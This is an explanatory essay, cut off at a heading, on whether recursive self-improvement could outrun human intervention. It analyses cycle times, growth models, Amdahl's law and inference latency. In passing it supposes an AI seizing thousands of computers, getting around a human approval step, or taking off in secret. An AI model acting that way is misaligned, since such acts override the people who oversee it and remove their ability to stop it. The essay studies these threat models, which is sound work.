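# Hard takeoff on machine timescales: could an AI improve itself in microseconds, before people can intervene?

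## The idea of a takeoff too fast for people to stop

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical rise of artificial intelligence from roughly human level to far beyond it, so fast that people cannot respond while it happens. It is also called a fast takeoff or, in online debate, "foom". The usual proposed cause is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work that makes AI better and each improved system does that work better than the last. AI already does some of this work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points to AI that has found better algorithms for training neural networks, helped write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, for everything from people doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it.

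In the most extreme version of the idea, an AI would improve itself on the timescale of a computer's own operations, in microseconds (millionths of a second), before anyone could intervene.

A person waiting to press a button when a light comes on takes about a quarter of a second, or 250,000 microseconds, to press it. Psychologists call this simple reaction time, and *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) describes it as the minimal time needed to respond to a stimulus. Francis Galton, who first measured it in the 19th century, recorded times below 190 thousandths of a second in young subjects. These times assume the person already knows what the light means and what to do about it. An engineer who has to work out whether an odd reading comes from a broken sensor or a runaway AI needs minutes at least, and a company or government that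 has to agree on a response may need days.

A takeoff that lasted a tenth of a second would be over before even the quickest person could react, so it wouldn't need to happen in microseconds to be too fast for people to stop. The microsecond figure comes from the speed at which computers work, and from the assumption that a mind made of computer operations could remake itself that quickly too.

### From Good's explosion to hard takeoff

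The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for the self-improvement loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

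If a machine can design a better one, it follows only that there will be one better machine. The argument leaves open how much better that machine would be and how long it would take to arrive. If every gain were half the size of the one before, an infinite series of gains would add up to only twice the first, which would not be an explosion.

Good described the pace of progress in months. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had expected medicine and other pressing problems to "make giant strides every month" once such machines existed. He explained in a note that by "explosive" he meant far faster than anything before in any science. In both papers he put electronic components at something like a million times faster than neurons. But in 1965 he used that figure to estimate how much hardware a machine would need, and concluded that even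 with such fast parts it would probably have to run a vast number of them in parallel. His 1962 machine would also improve matters by designing "a far more economical and larger machine", which somebody would then have to build, so the cycle could not run in microseconds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, described a takeoff that needs no factory, in which an AI rewrites its own software. He wrote his essay "Hard Takeoff" in late 2008, while debating the subject on a blog with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the whole exchange. Yudkowsky explained the effect with a bond. An investor who puts in a fixed sum and never reinvests the returns gets growth in a straight line, y = mt, where y is the total return, t is time and m is a constant. An investor who buys more bonds with the returns gets growth in proportion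 to what is already there, dy/dt = my, which gives the compound-interest curve y = e^(mt). Human researchers have improved their knowledge and their tools, but always with the same brains. An AI that improved its own thinking would also get better at making further improvements, much as reinvested returns earn returns of their own. Yudkowsky expected such a process either to stop quickly, because improvements no longer led to further improvements, or to keep accelerating. He thought it unlikely that the returns would diminish at exactly the rate needed for people to follow its progress comfortably.

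Yudkowsky had other reasons for expecting a jump. An AI improving itself only slowly might rent or seize thousands of computers, which would give it more hardware for every later improvement. He asked readers to compare the growth of our ancestors' brains, about fivefold in five million years, with an AI spreading onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Processors are also so much faster than neurons that getting AI right might mean that high-grade thought "suddenly dropped into computer time".

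That last phrase is where the microsecond version began, but the equation doesn't support that version. The pace depends entirely on the constant m, and the bond example gives no value for m. A system that doubles its ability every ten years satisfies dy/dt = my exactly as well as one that doubles it every microsecond. Yudkowsky himself wrote that he did not believe any mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff in numbers.

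A few days later, Yudkowsky offered some numbers anyway in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* (2008). He argued that if an AI takes off at all, it will probably do so in fewer than 10^15 sequential operations (computing steps done one after another) or in more than 10^19. On a processor that performs two billion a second, that means less than about a week or more than about a century. He reasoned that physics allows timescales from the extremely short up to the age of the universe, and the gap between a week and a century is a small part of that scale, so a takeoff is unlikely to fall within it.

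As a warning against assuming that machines will keep to a human pace, this seems fair. As an estimate it is weak, and Yudkowsky himself called it "pretty naive". The same reasoning would give plenty of weight to a takeoff that finishes in ten operations, which nobody believes in, because it takes some amount of computing to devise an improvement and some more to check it. The duration has to come from what those steps cost. (A microsecond on his processor is 2,000 operations, or half a trillion times fewer than the lower of his two figures.)

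### How fast is fast?

The best-known scale of takeoff speeds comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom wrote that in a fast takeoff "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost". *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his chapter, sets out the simple model behind the scale. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort applied to improving it ("optimization power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). If the system supplies more and more of the effort itself, that effort grows along with its intelligence, as in Good's loop. But the system can also become harder to improve, which slows the growth.

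The shortest unit on Bostrom's scale is minutes. Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean weeks or hours. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sums up his view as anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Their critics argue about the same timescales. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* takes foom to mean "only days or hours", and *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls even days or hours "simply absurd", arguing that scientific and engineering projects do not work that quickly.

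A day has 86.4 billion microseconds, so predicting a takeoff in microseconds is a far stronger claim than Bostrom or Yudkowsky made. Both of their accounts would fit an AI that needs an afternoon to redesign itself, so their arguments alone can't support the prediction.

### The argument, step by step

To see what the stronger claim requires, it helps to fix a few words. A cycle is one pass round the loop: devise a change, make it, test it, and put the improved system to work on the next change. Cycle time is how long that takes; Ord, who makes it the pivot of his mathematics, calls it "generation time". A closed loop is one in which no step waits for anything outside the machine, whether a person, new hardware or an experiment in the world. Machine time is the timescale of a computer's own operations, from nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to milliseconds (thousandths). The argument then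 goes like this:

1. An AI's improvements make it better at improving AI.
2. Every step of a cycle can run in machine time.
3. No step waits for a person or for the outside world, so the loop is closed.
4. The gains continue long enough to matter.
5. So the change is over before anyone can act, and it bypasses human judgement.

Good argued for premise 1 and more or less took premise 4 for granted. Yudkowsky argued for both. A takeoff in microseconds, however, depends on premises 2 and 3, which can fail separately. If each new version of the AI has to train for a month inside a data centre, the loop is closed because nothing outside the machine holds it up, but premise 2 fails because a month is not machine time. If the AI does all its own work in a millisecond and then waits for an engineer to click "approve", its steps are fast enough, but premise 3 fails because the loop is open. LessWrong's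 *AI Takeoff*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum where much of this debate took place, gives two possible reasons for a soft takeoff, one that lasts years or decades. The learning algorithm may demand too much of the hardware, which would make premise 2 false, or the AI may depend on feedback that arrives at the pace of the real world, which would make premise 3 false.

One slow step is enough to make a whole cycle of self-improvement slow. If three steps take a microsecond each and the fourth takes an hour, the cycle takes about an hour, and making the three fast steps a thousand times faster would not noticeably shorten it.

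Premise 5 combines two claims, that nobody can act in time and that human judgement no longer plays a part. The first is a matter of arithmetic, given the cycle time and the number of cycles. The second is less obvious, because people may have exercised judgement earlier, when they decided whether to start the loop and within what limits.

### Fast, short and unstoppable

A fast cycle of self-improvement, a short takeoff and an unstoppable takeoff can each occur without the others, but people discussing takeoff tend to conflate them.

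A program could improve itself every microsecond and still take about eight days to double its ability, if each improvement added only one part in a trillion. If the improvements ran out after a thousand cycles, there would be no takeoff, because the program would be only about one part in a billion better than when it started a thousandth of a second earlier.

A takeoff can also be short without any cycle being fast. In the 2008 debate Hanson understood Yudkowsky to predict that an AI could go from unimportant to able to take over the world in roughly a week, and he guessed that this meant some sixty doublings of its capability. Sixty doublings in a week is one every 2.8 hours. If each cycle produced one doubling, the cycle could last ten billion microseconds and the AI would still be on schedule. To squeeze the same sixty doublings into a human reaction time, each would have to take about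 four milliseconds. (Yudkowsky thought Hanson's reading too steep. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, and then a gain of a hundredfold to a millionfold before it could develop nanotechnology, with more to come after that.)

Whether people can stop a takeoff depends on whether they know about it, as well as on how fast it is. Yudkowsky wrote to Hanson that his argument would hold just as well if the takeoff took two years instead of a week. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is "hardly unheard-of". Two years is about 250 million human reaction times, so if nobody intervenes in that time, the reason is secrecy, and processor speed has very little to do with it. Conversely, if a takeoff lasts only an hour, an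 operator who recognizes it and has a hand on the switch may well be able to stop it.

### In the loop and on the loop

How much the speed of an automated process matters depends on how a person oversees it, and engineers distinguish two arrangements. With a human in the loop, the next step waits for a person's approval. A banking app works this way when it holds a large transfer until the account holder presses "confirm", however long that takes. With a human on the loop, the process runs by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With cruise control, for example, the car holds its own speed and the driver brakes if something is wrong. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels about seven metres in the quarter of a second the driver needs to react, and the arrangement works because drivers normally leave more room than that.

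If a person must approve each cycle of self-improvement, and approval takes a minute while everything else takes a microsecond, each cycle takes about a minute however fast the machine gets. Premise 3 is false as long as the system actually waits for approval. A microsecond takeoff could begin only if somebody removed the approval step or the AI found a way around it.

A person on the loop, who supervises a system and can stop it, can only help if she has time to react. If she takes a quarter of a second to press the stop button after a warning light comes on, a loop with a one-microsecond cycle will complete 250,000 cycles in that time. If the gains take fewer cycles than that, the process will finish before she can stop it.

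## How the length of each cycle shapes the growth

No AI project starts out with microsecond cycles. If a self-improvement loop ever ran that fast, it would have to get there from cycles that take weeks or months, so a lot depends on whether cycles can keep getting shorter, and how far. Most mathematical models of self-improvement are no help with this, because cycle time does not appear in them. They start from the equation

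dA/dt = kA^r

where A is some measure of AI's capability, t is time, k sets the pace, and the exponent r measures how strongly existing capability feeds further progress. Yudkowsky's bond with its reinvested returns is the case r = 1, in which every doubling takes equally long. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is above 1, each takes less time, and the curve does something odd.

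If r = 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the second takes three months, the third six weeks, and so on. Together the doublings take one year, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1, so A doubles infinitely many times within that year. Starting from A = 1, with k = 1 per year, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), where t is in years. A reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and is undefined at t = 1. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and the curve steepens without limit as it approaches it.

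Any exponent above 1 has this effect. Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last, so the doubling times shrink by a constant factor and their sum is finite. An exponent closer to 1 only postpones the date, as the roboticist Hans Moravec showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). With k = 1 and an exponent of 1.01, growth reaches infinity in a hundred years instead of one. Moravec also found growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord gives a family of such equations. The simplest is dA/dt = A log A, which makes capability grow as an exponential of an exponential.

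Hardly anyone who works on these models seems to expect infinite intelligence. Ord treats the date when A becomes infinite much as physicists treat singularities in their equations, as a sign that something the model leaves out must change the growth before then. A can also become infinite without an intelligence explosion. If A is the average time an AI works on a set of tasks before it makes a mistake, A becomes infinite on the day the AI stops making mistakes on them.

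### Loops move in steps

An AI that is building its successor keeps the ability it started with until the new version goes to work. The standard equation leaves out this delay because it assumes that capability rises smoothly and feeds back into further improvement at every instant.

Ord compares AI self-improvement to the feedback from a microphone placed too close to its speaker. The sound has to travel from the speaker to the microphone before it can be amplified again, so the volume rises in steps. If the two are thirty metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, and a smooth curve describes the rising volume well enough. In AI development, a step may last months or years, so a smooth curve can be misleading.

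A stepped version of the equation adds A² to A in each cycle. The smooth version is the r = 2 case above, which starts at 1 and reaches infinity after a year. If the stepped version also starts at 1 and each cycle takes a year, A is 2 at the end of the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million at the end of the next four. This growth is very fast, but A never becomes infinite, because only finitely many cycles fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true however large the finite gain per cycle is, as long as the cycle time is fixed or varies without falling below some minimum.

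A singularity therefore needs cycles that get shorter. Ord proves that it needs exactly two things:

- The cycle times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how a runner can cover infinitely many stretches of track.
- The gains must add up to infinity. They don't have to grow, and can even shrink, provided they don't shrink too quickly.

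Exceeding one condition cannot make up for falling short of the other. Ord illustrates this with two loops. In the first, the nth cycle lasts 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth cycle lasts 1/n^1.01, which is slightly less, and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second loop has a singularity. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on grows without limit, so the first loop would need infinite time to complete all its cycles, while A still grows without limit in the second loop, whose cycle times add up to about 100.6 units.

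Whether a loop has a singularity has little to do with how dangerous it is, as an example with numbers shows. Let the unit be a year and let A start at 1. The loop without a singularity takes A to 2, 8, 2,048 and then, a little over two years in, to a number 620 digits long. The loop with a singularity has added about 2 to A by that time, and about 14 after its first million cycles, which take some thirteen and a half years. The loop with a singularity would be the safer one to live with, even though its A eventually goes to infinity.

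Microsecond cycles don't depend on the Zeno condition either. In the loop that never reaches infinity, the cycle time still eventually drops below a microsecond, after about 32 years and 32 trillion cycles. Ord's theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a microsecond loop is possible. It is useful here because it separates how much a cycle gains from how long the cycle takes. Discussions of takeoff usually blur the two by talking about doubling time. For example, a loop that doubles capability in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two. If monthly cycles bring bigger and bigger gains, the doubling time approaches zero, even though the AI's capability doesn't change for a month at a time.

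### A floor under the cycle time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycle times can shrink to zero. He estimates that the loops that might contribute to self-improvement take anywhere from decades, for developing a new way of making chips, to seconds, for an AI rewriting its own scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and organizes its work). The loops that take seconds affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at AI research. An AI that repeatedly redesigned its scaffold without changing the model would probably make some progress and then stall.

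If cycles have a minimum length, the shape of the growth after the loop reaches it depends on how much each cycle improves capability. Growth is linear if each cycle adds a fixed amount and exponential if it adds a fixed percentage. Ord finds exponential growth quite plausible, and sketches how the whole process might go. At first people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at the pace they can manage. As AI takes over more of the work, the cycles get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the cycles are as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Finally the improvements run out and growth levels off.

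That machine-speed stretch could be mild or frightening, depending on the minimum cycle length. If every cycle doubled the AI's capability, a one-month minimum would allow growth by a factor of about 4,000 in a year, and a one-day minimum would allow a factor of about 1,000 in ten days. Neither case involves a singularity or timescales close to a microsecond. Ord warns against taking comfort from his result, since even a tenfold speed-up of research would fit a decade of progress into each year.

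Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar limit with a different model, in which a gain in capability raises research productivity only after a delay. He defines a reproduction number R, much like the one in epidemiology, as the boost a gain gives to later research divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, gains amplify from cycle to cycle. More researchers and computers make them amplify faster, but only up to a rate of ln(R)/τ, where τ is the delay. With R = 2 and a delay of half a year, an extra gain can double every six months at best. For it to double every microsecond with the same R, the delay would have to be at most a microsecond.

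### Models that explode more easily

Several recent models leave the floor out, and get explosions more readily. They adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ their individual productivity. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β, which is positive, allows for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, growth is slower than exponential. But if the researchers are AIs on a fixed stock of computers, and A measures how efficiently they run, then every gain in A also adds researchers. The exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β, and whenever λ is larger than β, A reaches infinity in a finite time.

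*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a network of research fields that raise one another's productivity. It also adds a loop through the economy, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research plus 5% automation elsewhere produces a singularity within six years.

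Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an accessible toy model. It starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers. If the second doubling needs six papers and the third eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling needs only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and in the model infinitely many doublings would fit within eight months.

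Eth and Davidson then replace the papers with a single number, the returns to research, which is how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. (They call it r, but it is not the r of the growth equation. If ρ stands for their number, the exponent in the growth equation is 2 − 1/ρ, and both have their tipping point at 1.) Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With returns of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. With returns of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole series takes less than three months. An estimate they cite from past progress in image recognition has a median of 1.4 and a range from 0.8 to 2.4, so it leaves open whether the returns to AI research are above or below 1.

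Suppose each doubling in the eight-month explosion required a month-long training run, so that none could take less than a month. The first three doublings would take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and each later one would take a month. At eight months, when the smooth model goes to infinity, the single AI researcher would have become 64. That might still be a very big change, but people would have something like a month to look at each new version.

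Eth and Davidson acknowledge that real improvements come in steps, and they name the length of training runs as one of the two main obstacles to the explosion they describe. They answer that better algorithms have made training more efficient in the past, so training runs could keep getting shorter as the AI improves. Ord grants that this would speed up progress for a while, but he expects the shortening to stop at some hard limit.

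Even without a floor, the eight-month model stops describing anything real long before doublings take microseconds. Reaching a doubling time below one microsecond takes 102 doublings, after which the hardware that ran one AI researcher would have to run about 5 × 10^30 of them. If the original needed a billion billion operations a second, each would then get one operation every 160,000 years. Eth and Davidson don't claim the model holds that far, and they expect physical limits to slow progress eventually.

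It is also unclear what these models represent. Ord points out that an explosion in efficiency is an explosion of labour, which adds more and more workers without making any of them cleverer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that if enough weak researchers could always match a strong one, then some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, the researcher behind OpenAI's first GPT models. This seems wrong, which suggests that counting copies exaggerates what a purely efficiency-driven loop can do. Ord instead concludes that the labour models give a lower bound, since an AI that could improve its efficiency could also choose to improve its intelligence.

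The toy model has only a software loop, but progress in hardware can also feed back into AI research, and those slower loops may be more likely to sustain acceleration. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the chance that each of three loops could sustain acceleration alone: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Software has the lowest estimate, but it is the only loop that might run in machine time, because the other two depend on laboratories and factories.

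### A series that ends after four years

An old toy example illustrates shrinking cycles. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and then AIs take over the research that keeps it doubling. These AIs run on the computers they improve. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next one takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The whole infinite series takes 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years.

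Ord credits the idea, which he simplifies, to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that it would halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. The pace of growth then depended on how much money was spent on building more of them. If a year's spending, at the starting price of computing, bought as much artificial talent as the whole human field possessed, his equations reached infinity in 4.62 years. At a tenth of that spending it took 11.11 years, and at a hundredth 21.51. Solomonoff thought infinity was too high and settled on a hundredfold growth of the scientific community in eleven years.

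Yudkowsky posted the two-year version to a mailing list in 1996, concluding that computer power would become infinite four years after computer researchers reached human equivalence. Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness. Yudkowsky later more or less agreed. He used the series again in his 2008 essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, with eighteen months for the first doubling and nine for the second, but called it not "the tiniest bit realistic", partly because it covered faster minds and left out smarter ones.

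As arithmetic, though, it is instructive. These are some of the cycles in the four-year version:

| Cycle | How long it takes | Time left when it starts | Computing speed when it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 4 years | 1 |
| 5th | 6.5 weeks | 3 months | 16 times |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 2.9 days | 512 times |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 524,000 times |
| 29th | 0.24 seconds | 0.47 seconds | 268 million times |
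| 47th | 0.9 microseconds | 1.8 microseconds | 70 trillion times |

The cycle falls below a human reaction time after 28 halvings and below a microsecond after 46. Microsecond cycles therefore come at the end, filling less than two microseconds of a process that has been running for four years. They begin only when the computers are already 70 trillion times faster than at the start. If people were going to lose control of this loop, they would have lost it long before then, so picturing an AI that redesigns itself in microseconds gives a poor idea of the period in which they could still intervene.

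Even when cycles seem slow enough for people to monitor, there may be little time left to act. The tenth cycle takes 1.4 days, and the infinitely many cycles after it take another 1.4 days in total. When each cycle takes half as long as the last, the time left at the start of a cycle is twice the length of that cycle. A government that needs a month to act therefore has to begin while cycles still take more than two weeks and the computers are less than fifty times faster than they were at the start. The warning is longer when the cycles shrink more gradually. If each cycle is only 10% shorter than the last, the time left is ten times the length of the current cycle, so a one-day cycle would give ten days' notice.

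### The slowest step

The four-year series assumes that every part of a cycle speeds up along with the computers. A part that doesn't will hold up the whole cycle, and Amdahl's law puts a number on the effect. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. Let p be the share of the original time that faster computers can shorten, and s the factor by which they shorten it. The whole job then speeds up by

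S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

and however large s becomes, S never gets above 1/(1 − p).

Suppose that 99% of the original two-year cycle is thinking and computing. The other 1%, about a week, is spent waiting for something that faster computers can't speed up, such as a delivery of parts. Computers a thousand times faster would make the cycle about 91 times shorter. Even infinitely fast computers would make it only 100 times shorter, or 7.3 days. The series would no longer end after four years, and its pace would level off at about fifty doublings a year. That would still be astonishingly fast, but people would have about a week to intervene during each doubling.

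To get a two-year cycle down to a microsecond, the part that cannot speed up has to be smaller than one part in 63 trillion. One press of a button by a waiting engineer is 250,000 times too much. (Steps that can run side by side don't add up in this way. What counts is the longest chain of steps that have to wait for one another.)

It is harder to tell which steps are unavoidable than the formula suggests, because some apparent delays shrink as thinking speeds up. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines that chip research gets stuck and needs ten years of hard thinking to restart. Researchers who lived on the chips they designed would still need ten years of their own time, but if they ran 512 times faster than people, only about a week would pass for everyone else. Work with sensors and machinery speeds up only if the sensors and machinery do, and Yudkowsky notes that if they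 are the bottleneck, the equation should track their progress instead of the computers'. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that software progress may also be slowed by limits on computing power for experiments and on training data. A faster thinker may waste less of either, but thinking alone doesn't produce more of them.

### A takeoff without a loop

A hard takeoff doesn't have to come from a loop. One large enough jump would do.

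The usual candidate for causing a sudden takeoff is a hardware overhang, where the computers for running very powerful AI already exist and only the right program is missing. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so every developer who finishes a training run has a small overhang. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computers needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second, and that the number would reach the millions within a few years. If a training run produced the first AI to match a top human researcher, its owner could put millions of copies to work almost immediately, before the AI had improved itself even once.

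Eth and Davidson caution that the first AI to match human experts may need thousands of seconds of computing to do what an expert does in one second of thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. And if the students-and-Radford objection is right, even a vast number of copies might not get far beyond the best people.

Faster hardware can also cause a jump. Yudkowsky imagines giving his researchers, who run on computer chips, new chips from six doublings in the future. They know no more than before, but their progress in outside time becomes 64 times as fast once the chips are installed. He distinguishes a single gain like this from a loop. For example, a compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, can compile its own code. This makes the compiler faster once, but doing it again brings no further gain.

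Burtsev's most extreme scenario falls between a loop and a jump. Without any feedback, his model takes 72 years to get from roughly human-level AI to AI far above it. With very strong feedback it takes 0.45 years, less than the half-year delay before a gain feeds back into research. The work of earlier, weaker AIs therefore drives the whole transition, which ends before the first human-level AI has had any effect on research. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to make a forecast. They still show that a takeoff can be shorter than one cycle, so a long cycle doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff.

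The final switch to a new system could perhaps happen in a microsecond if that system is already loaded. But the slow work comes before the switch. Somebody has to buy the computers, start the training run and decide to use the result, and a person can say no at each of those points. The size of the jump is also limited, because it can only use existing hardware and ideas. Going further takes more cycles, however fast they run.

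Large jumps in capability can leave people unprepared even when each cycle is slow. Ord worries that self-improvement would make the step from each released model to the next larger, so that society never gets to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AIs. If each cycle took a year and gained as much as the field had in the previous ten years, people would have twelve months to prepare for a machine unlike anything they had dealt with before.

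## How much thinking fits into a microsecond

The main reason to expect an AI to improve itself extremely quickly is that computers run much faster than brains. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs through about three billion clock cycles a second, or 3,000 in a microsecond, and can start new operations in every cycle. If thinking is a series of steps, an AI might take those steps millions of times faster than a person.

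Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, bases this argument on the fact that some things can only happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the first engine. He calls the number of events in such a sequence its "serial causal depth". Neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second, such as recognizing a face, takes at most about a hundred steps in a row, even though billions of neurons work in parallel. Computers can take far more steps in the same time. If people had made one remark every five seconds for 150,000 years, their conversation would be about 10^12 remarks long. A single 2013 processor could perform about 10^14 operations, one after another, in a day.

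Suppose one tick of a processor could do the work of one step in the brain. The machine would then think 30 million times faster than a person, and could do a month of round-the-clock thinking in less than a tenth of a second, before anyone could press a button. But in a microsecond it would do only 30 seconds' worth of thinking, which is not long to redesign a mind. To do a year's worth in a microsecond, it would have to think about 30 trillion times faster than a person.

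### Why clock speed is not thinking speed

A processor core can add a few numbers in one clock tick, but fetching a number from main memory takes roughly a tenth of a microsecond. If every step of a calculation needs a new number from memory, only about ten steps fit into a microsecond.

A step in the brain, by contrast, can involve an enormous number of neurons. Yudkowsky points out that the chess champion Garry Kasparov, examining about two moves a second, could compete with the computer Deep Blue, which examined many millions of times as many. Better programs later played far above Kasparov's level on much less powerful hardware. We therefore learn little about how fast a machine thinks by comparing clock ticks with neuron firings. Timing existing AI systems is a better method.

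Language models produce text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The model is a huge collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in layers. To produce a token, the computer turns the text so far into numbers and passes them through the layers, each layer working on the output of the one before. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The computer picks one, adds it to the text and goes back to the first layer. It can't start on the fiftieth token until it has finished the forty-ninth, because the forty-ninth is part of the text it has to continue.

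A language model processes text faster than it generates it. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) explains that the computer processes the whole prompt in one phase, called prefill, and then produces the answer token by token in another, called decode. Models that reason before they answer write out their reasoning, so most of their thinking happens in decode, the slower phase.

### The cost of one token

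Processing a token requires about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight used. Many large models use only some of their weights, called the active parameters, for any one token. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second needs at least 200 microseconds for that, so in one microsecond it completes at most half a percent of the computation for one token.

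Moving the weights usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The chip has to read every active weight from memory at least once per token, which puts a simple limit on its speed. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as

T = B / S

where T is the highest possible number of tokens a second, B is how many bytes the memory delivers a second, and S is the size of the weights in bytes. If the 100 billion weights take up one byte each, and the memory delivers four trillion bytes a second, roughly what Nvidia's H20 chip manages, each token takes at least 25,000 microseconds. That is 125 times as long as the arithmetic. A small model on a good phone does no better, at about 19 tokens a second or 52,000 microseconds each.

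If the chip served only one user, its arithmetic units would sit idle for most of that time. Companies therefore process many users' requests together, so the chip reads a weight once and uses it for all of them. This greatly increases total output but doesn't make any single answer arrive sooner.

Total output can make AI look much closer to microsecond thinking than it is, because adding copies of a model doesn't speed up any one of them. A thousand copies, each writing a thousand tokens a second, together produce one token every microsecond. But each copy follows its own line of thought, which advances only once every thousand microseconds. Yudkowsky quotes a saying from the software industry that nine women can't have a baby in one month.

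### What more chips can do

Spreading the model over several chips does make a single answer faster. Each chip holds a share of every layer, so it has fewer weights to read. The catch is that the chips have to combine their results before they can go on to the next layer. Suppose the model has 100 layers and the chips must exchange results twice in each. The time per token is then roughly

t = S / (nB) + 200d

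where n is the number of chips and d is the delay in each exchange. For the same 100-billion-parameter model, this gives the following times per token, in microseconds:

| Number of chips | Delay of 10 microseconds | Delay of 2.5 microseconds | Delay of 0.2 microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5,125 | 3,625 | 3,165 |
| 128 | 2,195 | 695 | 235 |
| 1,000 | 2,025 | 525 | 65 |
| No limit | 2,000 | 500 | 40 |

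Going from 8 chips to 128 helps a great deal, even with slow connections. Beyond 128, adding chips makes almost no difference if the delay is 10 microseconds, because the chips spend nearly all the time exchanging data.

*LIMINAL* (2025) found a similar pattern in a more detailed model of Llama 3 405B, a large open language model from Meta. With ordinary memory, 128 chips with slow connections still beat a small group with very fast connections. Cutting the connection delay below 2.5 microseconds brought substantial gains, and with memory about ten times faster, that delay became one of the main limits on speed.

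Even with unlimited chips and the shortest delay in the table, producing a token takes 40 microseconds. To produce one in a microsecond, the chips would have to complete each exchange in five nanoseconds, and light travels only a metre and a half in that time.

Another approach is to make the chips much bigger. Cerebras, an American company, builds chips the size of a whole silicon wafer. According to *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), each chip holds 44 gigabytes of very fast memory, so the weights stay on the chip. A large model still needs several wafers, with the layers divided among them, and every token must pass through the layers in order. Different users' tokens can be in different layers at the same time. In VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model*, the company compares this to people queueing for bagels. But a user's next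 token can't start until the previous one has passed through every layer.

### The fastest models of 2026

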